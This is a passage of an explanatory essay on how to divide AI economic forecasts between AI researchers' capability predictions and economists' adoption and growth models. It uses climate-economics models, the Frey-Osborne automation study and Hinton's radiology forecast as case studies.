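# Should economists take AI capability forecasts from AI researchers? How the forecasting work is divided

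## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Economists, banks, international organisations and artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish forecasts of how AI will affect output, productivity, wages and employment. Each forecast depends on a technical prediction about what AI systems will be able to do in five, ten or twenty years. It also depends on an economic prediction about what firms, workers and governments will do with those systems, and how production and incomes will change as a result. Machine-learning researchers, who build AI systems, have expertise in the first subject and economists in the second. People in both fields disagree about whether economists should accept the technical prediction from the researchers and their employers without questioning it.

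Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by far more than economic forecasts usually do. Estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to compilations by AI Frontiers (*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026) and the economist Tom Cunningham (*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, 2025). An economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without AI would be 23 percent larger after ten years at the low end of that range and about sixteen times as large at the high end. By contrast, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists nine government and private forecasts of American growth for 2025 to 2029, which all lie between 1.9 and 2.8 percent a year.

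The compiled figures differ partly because some refer to productivity, others to a country's output, and the highest to world output, but this cannot explain a three-hundredfold difference. Karger and colleagues say the difficulty is that these are "joint forecasts" of what AI can do and how far it spreads through the economy. A reader who sees only the final number cannot tell whether it results from the forecast of capability or the forecast of adoption.

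### From capability to wages

Suppose a laboratory trains a system that reads medical scans. Several things have to happen before the system changes anyone's income, and different people know about each.

The system has to be able to read the scans. A *capability forecast* predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to judge this because they see how performance improves with more computing power and data, and they write the benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks that the field uses to measure progress.

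It also has to be cheap and reliable enough. A system can match specialists on a test and still cost too much per scan, or make rare errors that no hospital can accept. Researchers know what the computing costs and how often the system errs on their test cases. A *field specialist*, someone who works in the occupation or science that AI may change, has to judge which errors matter. In this case that is a radiologist. People also differ on whether "capability" includes cost and reliability. Karger and colleagues told their survey respondents to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and as reliably as humans do today. A researcher who counts the first successful demonstration will give an earlier date, but neither definition is wrong.

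The next idea is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use by firms and households. Its speed varies widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares electricity with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison probably overstates how quickly AI spreads, since opening an account is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory or a radiology department around a new machine. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a study of AI in companies, draws on older research that divides adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Most failures come in the last two stages,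 after the organisation has decided to go ahead.

AI Frontiers lists device regulation, malpractice liability, insurers' reimbursement codes and state credentialing boards among the obstacles to medical AI. Economists know from many earlier technologies how long diffusion tends to take. Radiologists and hospital managers know which of these rules will delay a scan-reading system and which are formalities. A forecaster who consults only one of these two groups therefore misses some of what is known about this link.

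Economists study the next step, which is whether using AI raises output. Their usual measure of technological progress is *total factor productivity* (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a hospital treats more patients with the same staff and equipment, its TFP has risen. American TFP has lately grown by about 1 percent a year, and Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information-technology boom of the late 1990s added roughly 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth. By that standard, one extra percentage point a year from AI would be a large increase.

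A large improvement in one task may add very little to the total because of *bottlenecks* (also called "weak links"), steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process. If reading the scan takes a tenth of the time between a patient's referral and treatment, a machine that reads it instantly shortens the wait by only a tenth. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the pace of innovation even when machine intelligence is unlimited. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ both people and AI, gives a different reason for small effects. People have different weaknesses, while copies of an AI model largely share the same ones, so a well-assembled human team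 can outcompete a more competent AI.

Wages and jobs come last, and theory gives little guidance on them. As Karger and colleagues note, standard models don't determine how rapid technological change affects employment in the short run, partly because automating some human tasks often makes the remaining ones more valuable. An economist has to know how often AI replaces workers, how often it assists them, and how easily displaced workers can change occupation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give the example of a software engineer who may find it difficult to become an electrician.

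Few people forecast this whole chain. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, found a number of explicit forecasts of AI capability but far fewer of how strong AI would affect GDP, employment or wages. Sarma and colleagues say that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when the economy will change. So one person may predict artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) by 2030, another may predict no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. This explains some of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the timing of AI progress itself.

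### Putting a divided forecast back together

If AI researchers forecast the technology and economists forecast its effects, somebody has to combine the two answers. Scenarios make this possible. A *conditional forecast* is a prediction of an outcome on the assumption that a stated scenario comes true, for example growth in 2030 *if* AI progress has been rapid. An *unconditional forecast* is an all-things-considered prediction, one that already weighs every scenario by its probability. Elementary probability theory connects the two:

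expected growth = the sum, over all scenarios, of (probability of the scenario × growth expected in that scenario)

If *g* is growth and *s* is a scenario, expected growth is E[*g*] = Σ P(*s*) × E[*g* | *s*]. AI researchers supply the probability of each scenario, P(*s*), and economists supply the growth expected in that scenario, E[*g* | *s*].

Here is an example with invented numbers. AI researchers give slow progress a probability of 20 percent, moderate progress 50 percent and rapid progress 30 percent. Economists expect annual growth of 2 percent if progress is slow, 3 percent if it is moderate and 6 percent if it is rapid. Then:

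(0.2 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 6) = 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.7 percent a year

The 3.7 percent growth figure is an average across three quite different scenarios, none of which has growth of 3.7 percent. To see which group's judgment matters more, one can change one group's numbers and hold the other's fixed. All the figures below are again invented.

| Case | Probability of slow / moderate / rapid progress (AI researchers) | Growth in each scenario (economists) | Expected growth |
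|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 / 50 / 30 percent | 2 / 3 / 6 percent | 3.7 percent |
| AI researchers grow more confident of rapid progress | 20 / 30 / 50 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 4.3 |
| Economists expect twice the growth from rapid progress | 20 / 50 / 30 | 2 / 3 / 12 | 5.5 |
| Economists expect bottlenecks to hold growth down | 20 / 50 / 30 | 2 / 2.3 / 3 | 2.45 |
| Bottlenecks, and more confident AI researchers | 20 / 30 / 50 | 2 / 2.3 / 3 | 2.59 |

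Moving 20 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress adds 0.6 percentage points to expected growth, while doubling growth in the rapid scenario adds 1.8. The economists' numbers matter more in this example, and part of the reason applies to any forecast made this way. However AI researchers spread their probabilities, expected growth must stay between the economists' lowest and highest growth rates, here 2 and 6 percent. Economists can move the forecast outside that range by changing the growth rates themselves. If they expect bottlenecks to hold growth to 3 percent even under rapid progress, the same 20-point shift in probability changes expected growth by only 0.14 percentage points, so disagreement among AI researchers about timing barely affects the growth forecast.

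A dramatic conditional forecast also has little effect on overall expected growth unless its scenario is fairly probable. Economists use the term *explosive growth* for economic growth around ten times faster than today's, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. At 2.5 percent an economy doubles in 28 years, and at 30 percent it doubles in under three. Suppose AI researchers gave rapid progress a probability of only 1 percent. If economists then raised their growth forecast for that scenario from 6 percent to 30, expected growth would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

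With 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario and the original probabilities, expected growth is 10.9 percent a year, and at this point the average starts to mislead. An economy that grew at 10.9 percent for ten years would reach 2.8 times its present size. But averaging the economy's size after ten years across the scenarios gives about five times its present size, because compounding has the largest effect where growth is fastest. Anyone planning pensions or public debt should average the sizes rather than the growth rates, and should probably look at the separate scenarios first.

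The sum gives a sensible answer only if both groups read the scenarios in the same way. Karger and colleagues combine research, coding and robotics in each scenario, and acknowledge that two respondents could choose the same scenario while assuming different mixtures of abilities. Suppose AI researchers assign a 30 percent probability to a future with highly capable software but clumsy robots, while economists have in mind a future in which robots also build houses. The sum then multiplies the probability of one future by the growth expected in another, and nobody could detect the error from the result. The scenarios must also cover every possibility without overlapping, so that the probabilities add up to one.

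AI researchers can finish their part of the sum before economists begin only if capability does not depend on the economy. But AI development costs money, and the amount available depends on how the economy is doing. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links AI development and economic output throughout the period it covers. If a disappointing decade for the economy would cut investment in AI, then the probability of rapid progress already includes an economic forecast made by people who are not economists.

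Each group also has to be competent in its own part. Understanding how an AI system works is a different skill from predicting what its successors will do in ten years, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts necessarily lack a track record on predicting artificial general intelligence. Economists have a similar weakness in the fastest scenarios. No developed economy has sustained growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, so any estimate of growth in those scenarios, high or low, goes well beyond the data.

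### Three positions

Economists could practise *deference*, adopting the technical forecast as their own input because AI researchers are better placed to make it. They could instead use the forecast as one of several scenarios without vouching for its probability, as Korinek and colleagues do in setting out three scenarios with no probabilities attached. Or economists and AI researchers could build the forecast together.

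## Climate economics: scientists' projections in economists' models

Economists have used projections from natural scientists since about 1990, when they began to build climate science into models of economic growth. An *integrated assessment model* is a set of equations that joins a simplified economy to a simplified climate. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the United States and other governments have used to calculate the *social cost of carbon*, the money value of the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). William Nordhaus (1941–2026), the Yale economist who created DICE, shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Epoch AI's GATE applies the same type of model to AI.

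### How DICE works

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. The model moves forward five years at a time and works through the same steps in each period:

1. *Output.* Labour and capital produce the world's output, and total factor productivity grows over time.
2. *Emissions.* Production releases CO2. The amount per dollar of output falls at first by 1.5 percent a year without any new policy, and governments can cut emissions further at a cost.
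3. *Concentration.* Some of the CO2 stays in the air, while oceans and land absorb the rest. They absorb a smaller share as emissions grow. After a century, 30 percent of a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon would still be in the air, against 70 percent of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes.
4. *Temperature.* The extra CO2 traps heat, and the oceans delay the warming. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of the CO2 concentration, which DICE sets at 3.0°C.
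5. *Damage.* Warming reduces output. If *T* is the warming in degrees since pre-industrial times, the share of output lost is 0.003467 × *T*². This *damage function* gives a loss of 3.1 percent at 3°C and 7.0 percent at 4.5°C.
6. *Feedback.* Nobody can consume or invest the lost output. Lower investment means less capital, and so slightly lower output and emissions in later periods.

A computer then searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives people the greatest well-being over time, with future well-being counting for less than present. Under current policies, the model projects 3.6°C of warming in 2100 and a loss of 4.4 percent of that year's output. On the path where costs and benefits balance, it projects 2.6°C of warming in 2100.

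Economists took from climate scientists an estimate of how much warming follows from a given amount of CO2. Each group could then work on its own equations, and a computer could solve them together. Economists could not have used a finished temperature forecast, because future temperature depends on emissions, which depend on economic growth. AI forecasters face the same difficulty wherever investment drives capability.

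The numbers in DICE-2023 come from several places.

| Part of the model | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Levels off near 10.8 billion | United Nations projections |
| Carbon cycle | Absorption weakens as emissions accumulate | A published climate-science model called FAIR |
| Climate sensitivity | 3.0°C | Centre of the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
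| Cost of replacing the last fossil fuels | $515 per tonne of CO2 in 2050 | Median of detailed energy models |
| Damage at 3°C | 3.1 percent of output | The modellers' synthesis of published studies, plus their own judgment |
| Discount rate | 4.5 percent a year at first, then falling | The modellers' choice, informed by market returns |

Barrage and Nordhaus's damage figure combines 1.6 percentage points from published estimates of economic losses with 1.0 from a study of climate tipping points by Simon Dietz and colleagues. They added another 0.5, based on judgment, for effects that the studies leave out.

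The climate sensitivity that DICE takes from climate scientists has held up better than the economists' own damage estimate. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) report in *Climate Change Policy* that the original 1992 DICE also had a climate sensitivity of 3°C, but its estimate of damage at 3°C of warming was only 1.33 percent of output. Over thirty years of revisions, the damage estimate has more than doubled while the climate sensitivity has stayed the same.

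### The same warming, different costs

Nordhaus had early evidence that the damage estimate was the weak point. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus 1994), published in *American Scientist*, he interviewed 19 people, counting himself, about the economic effects of warming. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists and engineers. He gave them three warming scenarios: 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. Because the scenarios specified the warming, respondents only had to estimate how much lower world output would be in each case.

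Eighteen people answered. Roughgarden and Schneider reproduce their replies and the averages for three groups.

| Group | Average loss, 3°C by 2090 | Average loss, 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0 percent | 38.5 percent |
| Environmental economists | 6.6 percent | 13.3 percent |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5 percent | 3.9 percent |

Natural scientists' best guesses of the loss were about nine times those of mainstream economists at 3°C and about ten times at 6°C, well below the 20 or 30 times sometimes claimed. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, put the gap at 30 times, citing a sentence in which Nordhaus gives a ratio of one to 30. But the sentence, as they quote it, is about the potential for a "calamitous outcome", so the ratio probably describes how likely each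 group thought a catastrophe was.

Even the ninefold gap rests on very few people. The natural scientists' average equals the mean of two answers, 21 percent and 5 percent. Besides the person who answered 21 percent, only one person in the survey expected a loss above 5 percent at 3°C. That person must have been an environmental economist, because that group's average of 6.6 percent would otherwise be impossible. Since one of the two highest forecasts came from an economist, training in economics did not by itself produce a low number, and familiarity with the subject may have mattered as much.

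Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a loss, which no advance in climate science would settle. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected large losses also tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, and therefore outside GDP. One economist told Nordhaus that the existence of species was irrelevant to his answer, except as a source of drugs.

The nineteenth person, a climate scientist, refused to give any figures. "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates," he wrote, when all they had from climate science was a global average temperature. That average doesn't describe rainfall, storms or the speed of change, so economists who use a damage function with temperature as its only input have to ignore these or assume that they move in step with temperature.

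The choice between the groups had large consequences for policy. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' answers into DICE, the best carbon tax was about six times as high as in the original model. Nordhaus's own analysis of uncertainty used a trimmed average that dropped the three highest and three lowest answers, which, according to Roughgarden and Schneider, removed every natural scientist's answer.

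*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018), a later and much larger survey, found a smaller gap. It asked 6,833 researchers with highly cited climate publications how likely various losses of GDP were. The climate scientists' answers implied a social cost of carbon of around $300 a tonne or more, and the economists' answers about $170. Both figures are uncertain because only about 9 percent of those contacted gave usable replies, but both were far above the US government's estimate at the time, roughly $40. In Karger and colleagues' 2026 survey on AI, people who assumed the same technical progress similarly disagreed about its economic effects.

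### The argument over damage functions

Pindyck objects to integrated assessment models mainly because their damage functions lack a clear basis in theory or data. Nobody has observed a modern world economy at 3 or 4°C of warming, so economists have had to estimate the losses indirectly. Keen and colleagues criticize the two most common methods.

One method is to add up losses industry by industry. In 1991 Nordhaus classed about 87 percent of American output, including manufacturing, finance and government, as almost unaffected by climate because the work is done indoors or underground. Eleven of the 18 studies that the IPCC cited in 2014 used this method. Keen and colleagues reply that floods and fires reach factories too, and that factories need power, materials and workers who can survive outside.

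The other method compares warm and cool places today and treats the difference in income as the effect of temperature. Florida is warm and prosperous, but it can buy grain from Iowa. If Iowa's climate becomes like Florida's, both states will need another supplier. Comparing places that trade with each other therefore cannot show what happens when all of them warm together.

Pindyck argues that the chance of a catastrophe accounts for most of the social cost of carbon, because at ordinary discount rates moderate losses many decades away are worth little today. Damage functions contain almost no information about that chance. He cites Nicholas Stern, who criticised the way the models handle the probability of very large warming, and Martin Weitzman, who argued that the distribution of losses has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an extreme loss shrinks slowly as the loss gets bigger,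 and that this implies a high cost of carbon. In Pindyck's own survey, the estimated cost depended less on the shape of the tail than on the respondent's profession. Economists' answers implied between $153 and $203 a tonne, depending on the distribution he fitted, and climate scientists' answers implied between $291 and $326.

Keen and colleagues also describe a case in which an economist consulted scientists' work but misread it. Nordhaus cited a 2008 paper by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and others as grounds for leaving tipping points out of DICE. He wrote that they had found no critical tipping element with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached 3°C. But the 300 years was the time an ice sheet takes to melt once melting has begun. Lenton and his colleagues warned in the same paper that several tipping elements could reach their critical point this century. Lenton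 also co-wrote the critique, so he is not neutral, but the passages quoted in it support his reading. An economist who uses a scientific finding needs to understand what the number measures, and a scientist on the team would probably have caught this mistake.

The modellers concede part of the criticism. In the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on the damage equation, which they fitted to estimates for 1 to 4°C of warming. They defend simplicity by arguing that a small model makes trade-offs visible and lets researchers test uncertain assumptions one at a time. As an example, they substitute a damage function, based on work by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 9 percent. This raises the social cost of carbon for 2020 from $66 a tonne in their baseline to $124. Their argument is a good defence of using DICE to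 compare policies under moderate warming, but it doesn't address Pindyck's criticism about catastrophe, since Barrage and Nordhaus agree that their smooth curve does not reflect possible thresholds.

They can also point out that the discount rate, which determines how much weight the future gets, matters even more. With a constant discount rate of 5 percent, DICE gives a social cost of carbon of $32 a tonne, and with 1 percent it gives $485. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), which uses a newer model called GIVE, estimates $185 with a near-term rate of 2 percent. DICE at 2 percent gives $176, so most of the apparent disagreement between the two models comes from the discount rate. Choosing that rate is partly an ethical question, and climate scientists have no special authority on it.

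Damage estimates have not converged since. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that one further degree of warming would lower world output by 12 percent, almost four times the loss DICE assumes for three degrees. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz projected in *Nature* the same year that warming would cut world income by 19 percent by about 2050. They retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that the result depended heavily on faulty data for Uzbekistan. Many economists now favour faster action than DICE recommends. In a 2021 Institute for Policy Integrity survey of 738 economists, respondents widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs. The cost-benefit path in DICE-2023 cuts emissions by only 39 percent by 2050.

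### COVID-19: a forecast that changed behaviour

The feedback from the economy to the climate is slow and fairly weak. A loss of 4 percent of output in 2100 hardly changes the emissions that caused it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, the feedback took weeks.

Standard epidemic models divide people into susceptible, infected and recovered, and the simplest versions hold the rate of contact fixed. In *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (2020), the economists Martin Eichenbaum, Sergio Rebelo and Mathias Trabandt let people respond to the danger. In their model, people shop and work less as infections rise, which reduces deaths but deepens the recession. An economist who took a death toll from the fixed-contact model as an input would have started with too high a figure, because that model leaves out this response, so the medical and economic forecasts had to come from the same calculation.

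### Why deference was easier in climate

Temperature is a measurable physical quantity, so "three degrees of warming" means the same thing to a climatologist and an economist, and researchers can eventually check projections against measurements. Many research teams also build climate and carbon-cycle models independently, so an economist can see how closely the models agree. Such comparisons showed that the carbon cycle in earlier versions of DICE left out the weakening of natural carbon absorption. The 2023 version corrects this.

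Economists don't have to choose among climate scientists, because the IPCC, a standing body, assesses the research for governments. Barrage and Nordhaus could take the centre of its published range for climate sensitivity, and anyone who doubts their choice can look up the rest. DICE is also public, so critics can change one assumption and keep everything else. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) uses the code of the 2013 version, and *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) adds deaths from heat and cold to the 2016 version.

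Damage estimates had the public models but little of the rest. *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change* (Nordhaus and Moffat, 2017) found only 36 usable estimates in 27 studies, along with many errors in an earlier compilation by the economist Richard Tol. Tol described the researchers as a "reasonably small and close-knit community" at risk of group-think. The IPCC did not fix this, as its 2014 chart of damage estimates had 19 points, one of which was the 3.6 percent average from Nordhaus's interviews twenty years earlier. No one can measure the loss directly either, because no one can observe the same world economy without warming.

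## Job-by-job predictions by machine-learning researchers

In two well-known forecasts about AI and work, machine-learning researchers judged whole occupations, so they answered part of the economic question as well as the technical one. Climate scientists, by contrast, gave economists temperature forecasts and left them to estimate the cost of warming. The first AI forecast is a 2013 study that rated 702 American occupations, and the second is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice about training radiologists. Enough time has passed to compare both with what happened.

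### Seventy labels and 702 occupations

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers could not drive in traffic, because it was hard to imagine anyone finding all the rules behind a left turn across oncoming cars. Six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, recall this mistake in *The Future of Employment* (2013). The mistake is a fair argument for consulting engineers, as they did.

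They drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department about which tasks machines could do. They and a group of machine-learning researchers then labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing only the jobs they felt most sure about. They read each job's description and task list in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks if enough data were available. An occupation counted as automatable only if the group thought a machine could do all of its tasks. They labelled cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants as automatable, but not nurses, lawyers or economists.

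Frey and Osborne believed that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task that didn't require one of three abilities machines lacked. They called these missing abilities *engineering bottlenecks* and matched them to nine measures in O\*NET.

| Engineering bottleneck | What machines found hard in 2013 | O\*NET measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
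| Creative intelligence | Telling a valuable new idea from a merely new one | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Recognising emotions as they arise and responding sensibly | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

A statistical model called a *classifier* then extended the 70 labels to all 702 occupations:

1. Each occupation becomes a list of nine numbers, its O\*NET scores.
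2. From the 70 labelled occupations, the model estimates a function *f* of those nine numbers. The more automatable an occupation looks, the higher its *f*, and occupations with similar scores get similar values. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a method that lets *f* follow a curve where the data suggest one.
3. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)) turns *f* into a probability. An *f* of 0 gives 50 percent, an *f* of 2 gives 88 percent, and an *f* of −3 gives 5 percent.

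Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. The model scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers' judgments therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test cannot show that those judgments were right. As Frey and Osborne acknowledge, nobody can check a label until a machine has taken over the job.

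The model's predictions contradicted some of the labels it was trained on. The group had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94 percent probability of being automatable. It gave surveyors, whom the group had labelled automatable, a probability of 38 percent. Frey and Osborne treat such changes as corrections of likely mistakes. But the group had felt sure about these jobs, so the nine scores may leave out something that a person reading the job description noticed.

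The high-risk group consisted of occupations with at least a 70 percent probability of automation. It accounted for 47 percent of American employment, or about 65 million jobs. Telemarketers ranked highest, at 99 percent.

That figure describes jobs that could be automated, but it is easy to mistake for a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne give no firm date, calling the jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The figure leaves out adoption, which they expected to depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. It also doesn't predict pay or count the jobs new technology might create. Frey and Osborne state most of these limits plainly, but they also encouraged the misreading by describing their scale of probabilities as a rough timeline and writing that most transport workers and the bulk of office staff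 were "likely to be substituted by computer capital".

### From whole jobs to tasks

Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. They started from Frey and Osborne's own probabilities and changed only how they described jobs.

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability. Arntz and colleagues, who are economists, used an international survey in which individual workers report the tasks they do at work. They attached the 2013 probabilities to the American workers in the survey. Because the survey records only broad occupational groups, each worker began with several possible probabilities, and the method gave most weight to those that best fitted the worker's tasks. They estimated how the probability varied with a worker's tasks, education and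 other characteristics, and used the result to predict a separate probability for each worker. Then they counted the workers whose predicted probability was 70 percent or higher.

The 2013 study gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation and retail salespeople 92 percent. Both are above the 70 percent line for high risk, so everyone in these jobs counts as high-risk. But machines handle group work and face-to-face contact badly, and only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks and 4 percent of retail salespeople do neither. If either is enough to bring a worker below the line, only those workers remain at high risk.

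The method probably explains some of the drop from 47 to 9 percent. Predictions from this kind of statistical model tend to bunch towards the middle, so fewer of them exceed a fixed cut-off. Arntz and colleagues did find fewer workers at both the safe and risky extremes. Their headline figure leaves out a worker at 65 percent, though a machine might take over much of that person's work. So 9 percent is a better estimate than 47 percent of how many jobs machines could take over completely, but a poor guide to how many would change.

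The choice of method mattered as much in other countries. Researchers who applied the American probabilities directly to German occupations had put 59 percent of German jobs at risk, but Arntz and colleagues found 12 percent. A later OECD paper by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini estimated about 14 percent across 32 countries. The disagreement is about what people do at work, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of that. Later forecasters have mostly rated tasks, as OpenAI's researchers did to produce the exposure ratings behind several growth estimates.

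### How the high-risk jobs have fared

More than ten years later, far fewer than 47 percent of American jobs have disappeared. The OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* followed 21 countries for about a decade and found that employment grew in all of them. It grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs, so the risk ratings gave some indication of which jobs would grow more slowly.

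The predictions may not have contained much new information. In *Will AI replace your job?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr compared each American occupation's growth in 2013–23 with its growth in the decade before. The change in growth was not correlated with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. If high-risk jobs grew slowly after 2013 but had not slowed down, they were probably growing slowly already. Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise found no general acceleration of job loss in the occupations that writers on automation often cite. Eleven of them grew by 13.9 percent on average between 2008 and 2018, according to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a summary of his study. Half of that period came before the 2013 forecast, so this is only a partial test.

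In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched 70 occupations to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and followed those occupations from 2019 to 2024.

| Risk group in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3 percent | Telemarketers, −51 percent | Models, +131 percent |
| Moderate | 18 | −6 percent | Production workers' helpers, −45 percent | Personal financial advisers, +29 percent |
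| Low | 16 | +8 percent | Mathematicians, −16 percent | Prosthodontists, +55 percent |

These averages give equal weight to tiny and large occupations. Without fashion models, the high-risk group would show a fall of about 6 percent, the same as the moderate group. Wages in the high-risk group rose by 26 percent, or about 23 percent without fashion models, close to the rise in the other two groups. The sample is also unusual, because Broady and colleagues took it from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot was most and least useful. It leaves out cashiers and long-distance truck drivers, and the period includes the pandemic in the middle. Still, the ranking did better here than in Dallas, and telemarketing jobs, at least, have declined as Frey and Osborne expected.

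The machine-learning researchers were supposed to be good at forecasting technology, but their forecast has held up poorly in one respect. Frey and Osborne thought creative and social work would hold out longest. They gave writers a 3.8 percent probability of automation, application developers 4.2 percent and mathematicians 4.7 percent, against 79 percent for drivers of heavy trucks. Broady and colleagues describe how language models have since made progress on both kinds of work. They cite Spotify's announcement that most of its developers no longer need to write their own code, and a University of Geneva study in which several models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. Writing and programming are now among the tasks AI helps with most. An economist who used the 2013 ranking as an input would have looked for the effects of AI in the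 wrong occupations.

### Hinton's advice on radiologists

Hinton's research on neural networks underlies modern AI and later won him a Nobel prize. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

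The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction from the advice. Hinton's expertise covered the prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but the advice to stop training people also depended on many things outside that expertise. A radiology residency, the specialist training that follows medical school, often lasts five or six years, and the doctor then works for decades. Anyone deciding in 2016 how many residents to train needed to know how many radiologists hospitals would want from about 2021 into the 2050s.

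The prediction about scans has partly come true. The best evidence is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results, reported by ecancer, had also shown 44 percent less reading work for radiologists.

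So AI can do a large share of the reading on one common type of scan, and the patients do at least as well. The trial doesn't test Hinton's full claim, because radiologists took part in both groups and nobody measured how well the AI would have done alone. Screening mammography is also a narrow task, since the reader only has to decide whether a breast may contain cancer. AI now does parts of the work on other images too. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists systems that measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and in some cases draft a preliminary interpretation.

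The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 percent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Residencies remain among the most competitive in American medicine, so young doctors have not followed Hinton's advice in large numbers. The government expects radiology jobs to grow another 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Hospitals are also short of the technicians who operate the scanners, by 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, according to Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said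 to stop training radiologists*.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". This revision is reasonable, but it doesn't justify his original advice, because image analysis alone would be a reason to close the training programmes only if radiologists did little else.

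### What radiologists knew

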